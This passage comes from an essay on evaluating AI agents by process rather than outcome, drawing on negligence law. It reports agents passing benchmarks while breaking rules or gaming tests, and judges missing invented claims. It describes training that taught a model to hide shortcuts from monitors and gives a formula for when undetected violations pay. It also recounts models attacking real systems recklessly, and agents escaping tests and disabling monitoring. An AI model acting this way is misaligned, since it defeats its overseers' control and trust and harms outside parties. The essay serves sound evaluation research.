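| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
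| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The first remedy added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, much as a judge might instruct a jury. It fixed the problem for Gemini 3.8 Flash but did little for Qwen 3.8 Max or Kimi K3. The second remedy used the same instruction after successes as after failures, and invited the writer to say if nothing needed to change. It worked better on average, but it changed two things at once, so we can't tell which one helped. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

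Some of the switching may have been reasonable. In half the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson's effect was only 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, the log had no such statement, and the effect was 18.1 points. Without that statement, a failure could be a sign that the tool had just broken, so only the smaller effect is a clear error.

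The models also named a tool but never ran it. The lesson repeated the news of the failure, so a plain reminder might have had some of the same effect. The remedies might also teach an agent to ignore every failure and keep using a broken tool. The experiment could not detect this, because none of its failures meant that a tool had become less reliable.

Kimi K3 never followed the bare instruction to use the worse tool, but its own lesson led it to choose that tool in one run out of eight. A developer who tested only whether the agent resists bad instructions in its memory would have missed this.

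### Runs that pass while breaking the rules

An agent that skips a required identity check but completes the task every time gets a perfect average score. Repeating the test can't reveal the omission if the scoring doesn't cover the identity check.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often this happens on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent gets written rules on matters such as refunds and cancellations. For the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, the researchers checked whether the agent had also followed the rules, described them accurately, reported data correctly, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

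| Agent and task | Credited with success | Success with no violation | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking by the benchmark's own measure, and lower once violations were counted. Newer models have replaced these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the reversal shows that a score based on results can favour the wrong agent.

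GPT-5 identified the violations, including those in its own runs. Cao and colleagues then checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. But they counted every violation equally, so misquoting a policy disqualified a run just as making a forbidden change to a booking did. The 78% therefore covers runs with any violation, however minor, and the share that would have harmed a customer is probably much lower.

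They also found that some successes were pure accidents. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry the action out. These are especially clear cases of an agent making an unsound choice and still succeeding.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports a similar review of a later version, τ³-bench. The review found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B, both small models. These figures include failed runs, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table.

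In medicine, an omitted step may endanger a patient. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined AI systems working through hospital cases. Among runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm (95% interval 42.9% to 66.9%). GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs, but 35.2% of those included such a decision. No patient was treated, so the harm was only potential, and a doctor's acceptable choices may carry risk too. By a stricter measure, 24.8% of the runs with an acceptable diagnosis included a clinically unacceptable decision.

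Software tests also leave things out. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR therefore treats the result as a warning about how people read benchmark scores, not as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

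*TensorBench* (2026) describes an audit of 1,393 coding runs for signs of gaming, such as weakened tests or empty changes. Five of the seven agents had rates of 1.5% or less, which suggests that most successes are not fraudulent. Gaming was common enough in the other two, Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1, that their pass rates are best read as loose upper limits.

### Checks that mistake good work for bad

A check can also be too strict. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for simulated robots, names both errors. A phantom success is credit for a run that did not fulfil the instruction, for example because the robot only passed through the accepted position. A silent failure is a run that fulfilled the instruction in a way the check did not accept.

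A test can reject valid solutions without anyone noticing, and the effect on scores can be large. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under tight security restrictions and reviewed cases where an agent had reached the stated goal but failed the test. On one task, none of 36 runs passed the original test. After they broadened the test to accept other valid solutions, 80.6% of runs passed. Repeating the original test would not have revealed the error.

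Failure can also make an agent look safer than it is. Singapore AISI (2026), a government-backed AI safety institute, warns that an agent that fails at a task may look safe only because it never got far enough to leak data. A test that checks only for leaks would give such an agent a good score.

*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as office workers, uses a scoring rule close to the law of negligence. A failed check counts against an agent only if, among other conditions, the agent could have known what was expected and could have done it. Most success checks have no such rule, so an agent can fail for missing a requirement that nobody told it about, which is a kind of strict liability.

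### When the ending gets into the test

Hindsight can distort a benchmark before any agent runs. To test medical agents, researchers usually adapt the records of real patients. An agent reads a short description of the patient, orders examinations and names a diagnosis. But the description often comes from a discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after learning the diagnosis. If the agent orders a test that the patient never had, another model makes up a result, often after reading the final diagnosis.

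In November 2026, Zhu, Li and Mao audited both steps in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, using the records of 27,489 emergency admissions. Benchmark builders had worried mostly about the invented test results, but the audit found no leak in them. Telling the simulating models the diagnosis changed the diagnostic signal in their laboratory results by at most 1.4 percentage points.

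The description of the patient had a much larger effect. Four models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses for the same 1,053 patients, reading a different version of the case each time.

| What the model read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Information from arrival: triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary of the kind benchmarks use | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

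The gaps appeared again in a registered replication with 1,091 other patients, at 11.1 and 18.1 points. Removing the names of diagnoses, the usual safeguard, did not change them. Words that hinted at the diagnosis remained, such as "melena", the medical term for black stools, which are a sign of bleeding in the gut. A doctor who knows about the bleeding is likely to mention the stools and leave out complaints that proved unrelated, much as Fischhoff's readers favoured facts that fitted the ending they were given.

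Part of the gap is legitimate, because emergency doctors talk to patients on arrival and the database has no notes from those conversations. Some patients surely mentioned the black stools themselves, so Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on hindsight. The four models were also small and fairly old. Six interactive agents also scored higher with the benchmark-style text, but their ranking barely changed. This bias therefore matters less to a buyer comparing two agents than to a hospital deciding whether either is good enough.

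An agent can also use hindsight within a task. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether an employee could have known by 5 March that a client might leave. If the agent answers yes because of a report dated 12 March, the answer may be correct, but the employee could not have read the report by then. A check of the final answer alone would accept a correct yes, even though the agent made the mistake that jurors in negligence cases are told to avoid.

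People who review a finished case face a related problem, because the decisive clue looks easy to find once they have read the whole file. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) measured this with GPT-5.5 on 181 medical cases that the model could diagnose when it had all the facts. When it had to request facts one at a time, it was right 33.1% of the time after three requests. The model also read each case in full, without being told the diagnosis, and picked the three most useful facts. A fresh session that read only those three facts was right 73.5% of the time.

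The first condition was at a disadvantage because some requests had returned nothing new. The gap was still about 30 points when the number of facts was equal. The model was far better at recognising the important evidence afterwards than at finding it beforehand, even though its medical knowledge was the same. A reviewer who faults an agent for not ordering the decisive test should therefore ask what pointed to that test before anyone had seen its result.

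## Does judging the process work better?

Process-based evaluation scores each step an agent took, given what it knew at the time. An agent that pays a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible would lose marks, even if the customer was eligible and got the right amount. Courts judge negligence in a similar way, and luck should affect this kind of score less than one based on the result. But the judge is usually an LLM, which may miss faults, flag good work, or accept the agent's stated reasons without checking them.

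### Marking each step in mathematics

Judging the process comes from research on mathematics problems, where a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. For example, a model that simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, so checking only the answer would reward the error.

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared training on final answers with training on feedback about each step. According to *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), the two methods could produce similar numbers of wrong answers, but models needed feedback on the steps to get the steps right. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that feedback on steps also trained better verifiers, which are models that check solutions.

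An agent's actions are harder to grade than the steps of a proof, because the grader must consider what the agent knew at the time. Whether a refund was careful, for example, depends on what the agent had read before paying it, while a proof step's validity doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Flynt adds that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

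Flynt's GroundEval deals with both problems by ignoring the reasoning. A program compares the documents an agent searched, opened and cited with a list of what it had to check and what it was allowed to see. It scores the answer and the route to it separately. The route counts for 60% of the total when the agent has to say what an employee could have known by a certain date, and for 70% when it claims that something never happened, because it should then have looked wherever a record would be. In one case study, an agent never opened the document its answer depended on. Two leading LLM judges still gave the answer at least 0.85 out of 1, while GroundEval gave it zero.

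A program like this catches only the violations somebody thought to list. A developer still needs a person or an LLM judge to assess whether an unlisted step was sensible.

### A test with known faults

Researchers usually check LLM judges against human reviewers, who make mistakes too. Mohammadi avoided this problem by planting the faults. In a simulated customer-support desk, a script handles every request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays the authorised amount or passes the case to a person, and then replies. To create a faulty run, a program changes one of these steps. The test set contains 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults.

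Four of the six faults leave the agent's reply unchanged. In these, the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the policy, asks for the policy on a product that doesn't exist, pays without checking eligibility, or pays the wrong amount. In the other two, the agent stops before finishing or adds an invented promise to its reply.

One judge read only the customer's request and the final reply, while another read every step and was told to check each one. Both used Qwen2.5 14B, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed. The table shows how many runs each judge flagged as faulty. The "real" columns give the difference, in percentage points, between each judge's flag rates on the faulty runs and on the correct runs they were made from.

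| Runs | Number | Reply judge: flagged | Reply judge: real | Step judge: flagged | Step judge: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reply, right result | 125 | 43% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Same reply, wrong result | 75 | 73% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50 | 50% | 16 | 18% | 18 |
| Stopped early | 50 | 100% | 66 | 96% | 96 |
| All faulty runs | 300 | 61% | 16 | 86% | 83 |
| Correct runs | 100 | 33% | | 0% | |

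### Why a raw detection rate misleads

The reply judge could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged, because it read exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the correct one. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of these faults, but it flagged the correct runs just as often. Paired discrimination, Mohammadi's term for the difference between the two flag rates, was therefore zero for these faults.

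The raw rates arose because the judge tended to flag certain kinds of request even when the agent had handled them correctly. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent passed the case to a person for a reason other than an earlier refund. Faults that can occur only in a refund therefore seemed easier to detect. A flag from this judge was no evidence of any of these four faults, because it was equally likely with or without the fault (a likelihood ratio of 1).

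Raw detection rates are also unstable. When Mohammadi ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the range of rates fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. A developer who watched only that figure would have thought the judge had become much worse, but it had been useless for these faults under both versions. An even smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest detection rate of any judge in the study, 99%, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones.

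The judges differed in both their instructions and what they read, so Mohammadi also tested the other combinations. A judge that saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to still scored 69 points on the faults that left the reply unchanged. It caught all 100 refunds paid without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice. Telling the judge to check each step raised the score to 100, but the same instruction achieved nothing on these faults when the judge was not shown the steps.

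### What the step judge missed, and what it costs

The step judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises (18%). One reply ended, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though no subscription appears in the record. The judge marked all six steps correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence but accepted it. The 50 runs used only four different invented sentences. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. The 18% is therefore weak evidence about promises in general. A separate check of the reply against the record might catch more, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

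Reading the steps took 10.4 seconds per run on one workstation, so a million runs a day would require about 120 such machines. Using the majority of three verdicts took 30.2 seconds and brought no measurable gain, largely because the verdicts often missed the same things. Of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed, 32 were missed by all three verdicts.

A program with eight fixed rules cost almost nothing and raised no false alarms. It caught every case of four types of fault but missed all the repeated lookups and invented promises. A developer could therefore run the rules on everything and use the step judge only on a sample of runs and on actions that are hard to undo.

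False alarms could do more than waste computing time. If the step judge never flags a correct run, all its flags are right, but 100 correct runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs are faulty, only about 55% of the step judge's flags would be right, compared with 9% of the reply judge's.

The planted faults were also unlike real ones. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests itself, and the automatic checks found faults in 13 runs, all of which had stopped early. The step judge flagged only 6 of these 13, and 4 of the other 47. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read as if it had solved the problem. The reply judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the other 47. The sample is small, and the automatic checks can't detect two of the six faults, but these results are a reason not to expect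 the near-perfect scores in actual use.

Making the list of steps stricter does not easily solve the problem. Mohammadi wrote a rule requiring the tools to be used in a fixed order. It caught all 50 repeated lookups, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other checks had passed.

### When training changes the record

Developers can also use a process judge to train a model, and training then favours whatever makes the record look good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task, such as writing code that only satisfies the test.

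Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If the solution features track the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the start. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, words about shortcuts stayed about as frequent, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model.

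After such training, reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weaker evidence of honest work. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 10% of its runs and never mentions one it didn't take. The chance that a run with no mention contains a shortcut would rise from 1.2% at the start of training to 3.9% at the end.

Legal rules that reward a paper record have a similar effect, as when boards bought letters from investment banks to satisfy the business judgment rule. Directors and their lawyers do this deliberately, but nobody intended the change in the Google model's record. An auditor's working notes may be a closer comparison, because they are useful only as long as she writes them to do her job. If her firm cut her pay for every doubt she wrote down, she would record fewer doubts and her audits would be no better.

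OpenAI had described this danger in March 2025 in *CoT Monitoring*, which found that a model reading another model's reasoning could detect shortcuts far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Rewarding clean reasoning helped under light training pressure, but under heavier pressure models learned to hide their intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommends that developers consider how their choices affect it. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

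Penalising only actions leaves part of the problem. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and pays a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Training favours breaking the rule when

gain in expected reward > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for success and loses 2 points if it is caught breaking the rules. It succeeds 60% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time outside them. Breaking the rules then earns more points on average whenever the monitor catches fewer than 15% of violations. Further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, so its score may rise while its conduct gets worse. This argument is based on incentives, not measurements, but the same reasoning led the warehouse owner to take no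 care when few of his neighbours would sue.

### Anthropic's review of its own models

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

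In its first report, in July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models, in their reasoning, kept calling the outside systems simulated. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It then tried to establish what evidence the models had at the time, focusing on three of the incidents.

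Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Anthropic took each tool result from that run, showed it to a separate copy of the model without the rest of the record, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, after about 1% of its actions.

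Courts can't run a test like this because they can't question a fresh copy of the defendant. But the test is itself slightly affected by hindsight. Asking "real or simulated?" directs the copies to the question that turned out to matter, and they had not read the earlier material in the run. Important evidence is easier to recognise afterwards, as Ling found with medical cases, so the 79% probably overstates how obvious the truth was during the run.

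Anthropic's reruns are stronger evidence. Researchers restarted the model at a chosen point and edited what it saw. When they added clearer signs of a real system at one decision point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was live stopped it from carrying out the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. Ignorance doesn't explain this behaviour well. In legal terms, the behaviour is closer to recklessness (consciously ignoring a serious risk) than to negligence.

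Claude Opus 4.7's conduct was closer to ordinary negligence. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered the company and almost never checked. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead with the attack much less often.

The third model, an internal research model, stopped its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real. A reviewer judging by the result would credit it for stopping. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most cases, so the original result may have been luck.

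The review also found a weakness in judging a model by its written reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims that everything was simulated misled them too. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for other incidents and found none as severe. The scan partly addresses the objection that reviewers study only cases that ended badly. But Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, so the scan would miss an equally reckless run inside a properly closed test. Anthropic was also judging its own products, but it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate separately.

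Most of the assessment concerns the models' conduct rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic does say that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents and that its testing before release gave no warning of such severe misbehaviour. A court would instead ask whether Anthropic should have foreseen the incidents.

### California's claim that an attack was foreseeable

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

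*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes Bonta's claims that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Bonta argues that this makes the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole community shares. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. The state still has to prove these allegations.

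CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) summarises the suit as saying that a lack of safeguards led to the attack. This headline claim combines two questions that a court should keep apart: whether the lack of safeguards caused the attack, and whether OpenAI should have expected such an attack. The attack itself is good evidence of causation, but the second question depends on what OpenAI knew, or could have found out, before July.

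Some of Bonta's evidence is more recent than that. According to Boone, Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using these reports to show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July would be like using the later X-ray to show that a doctor should have seen the tumour on the earlier one. They would help only if they described behaviour that the company had already seen by then, or that a reasonable test would have revealed. But Bonta also wants an order about future conduct, and the reports are plainly relevant to that. A judge would have to consider them when deciding on the order but set them aside when deciding what OpenAI should have foreseen.

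OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may help show that OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry, although under *The T.J. Hooper* a whole industry can be careless. If the laboratories had identified the challenge before the attack, the reply also weakens any claim that OpenAI was surprised. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, so that incident can't show what OpenAI knew in July.

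The best evidence would be documents from before the attack, such as records of agents trying to leave earlier tests, warnings from security staff, and estimates of what stronger isolation would have cost. A court could use them to compare the cost of stronger isolation with the risk as it looked at the time. If there were warnings, the court would also need to know how many similar warnings were not followed by an attack.

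### Combining the checks

Suppose a company's agent has deleted a customer's files and the company wants to know whether the agent acted badly. In a sound review, the step judge would read only the record up to the moment before the deletion and the action the agent chose, then say whether that choice was reasonable given what the agent had seen. The company would mix in similar decisions from runs that ended well, so that the judge couldn't infer the outcome from being shown a case and the company could measure how often the judge flags good decisions.

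Mohammadi's step judge read the final reply along with the steps, so his experiment can't show how much hiding the ending helps. Other evidence supports hiding it. For example, Dutch physicians rated the same care more harshly after a bad outcome, and Christian and Mazor found that blinding a model to information worked better than telling the model to ignore it. Hiding the ending also loses less information with agents than in court. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, the absence of a gun helped to show what the officer had seen, but an agent's record already contains nearly everything the agent saw.

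Because models can persuade a monitor, the judge should first read the actions and tool results without the agent's reasoning, and give a verdict. It can then read the reasoning and explain any change to its verdict. The company should avoid training the agent on the second verdict, because doing so may make the reasoning less informative, as happened at Google.

By rerunning the agent from the decision point and leaving it free to choose, the company can also learn how often the agent would make the same choice. This is how Anthropic found that one model's restraint may have been luck. To learn how risky the choice was, the company can fix the choice and let everything after it vary. Suppose 12 of 300 reruns of the deletion end in lost files. The risk is about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 7%. If lost files cost the customer $5,000 and asking first costs $2, the agent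 should ask under the Hand formula even if the risk is only 2%, because the expected loss is then $100. Measuring rarer harms would take many more reruns.

The reruns measure the true risk, which the agent may have had no way of knowing. If the record contained no sign of that risk, whoever gave the agent the tool is at fault.

The company should still check results, including whether every statement in the final reply matches the record, where the step judge was weakest. Results also test the procedure. If runs approved by the step judge keep ending in lost files more often than expected, the agent may be faithfully following faulty instructions.
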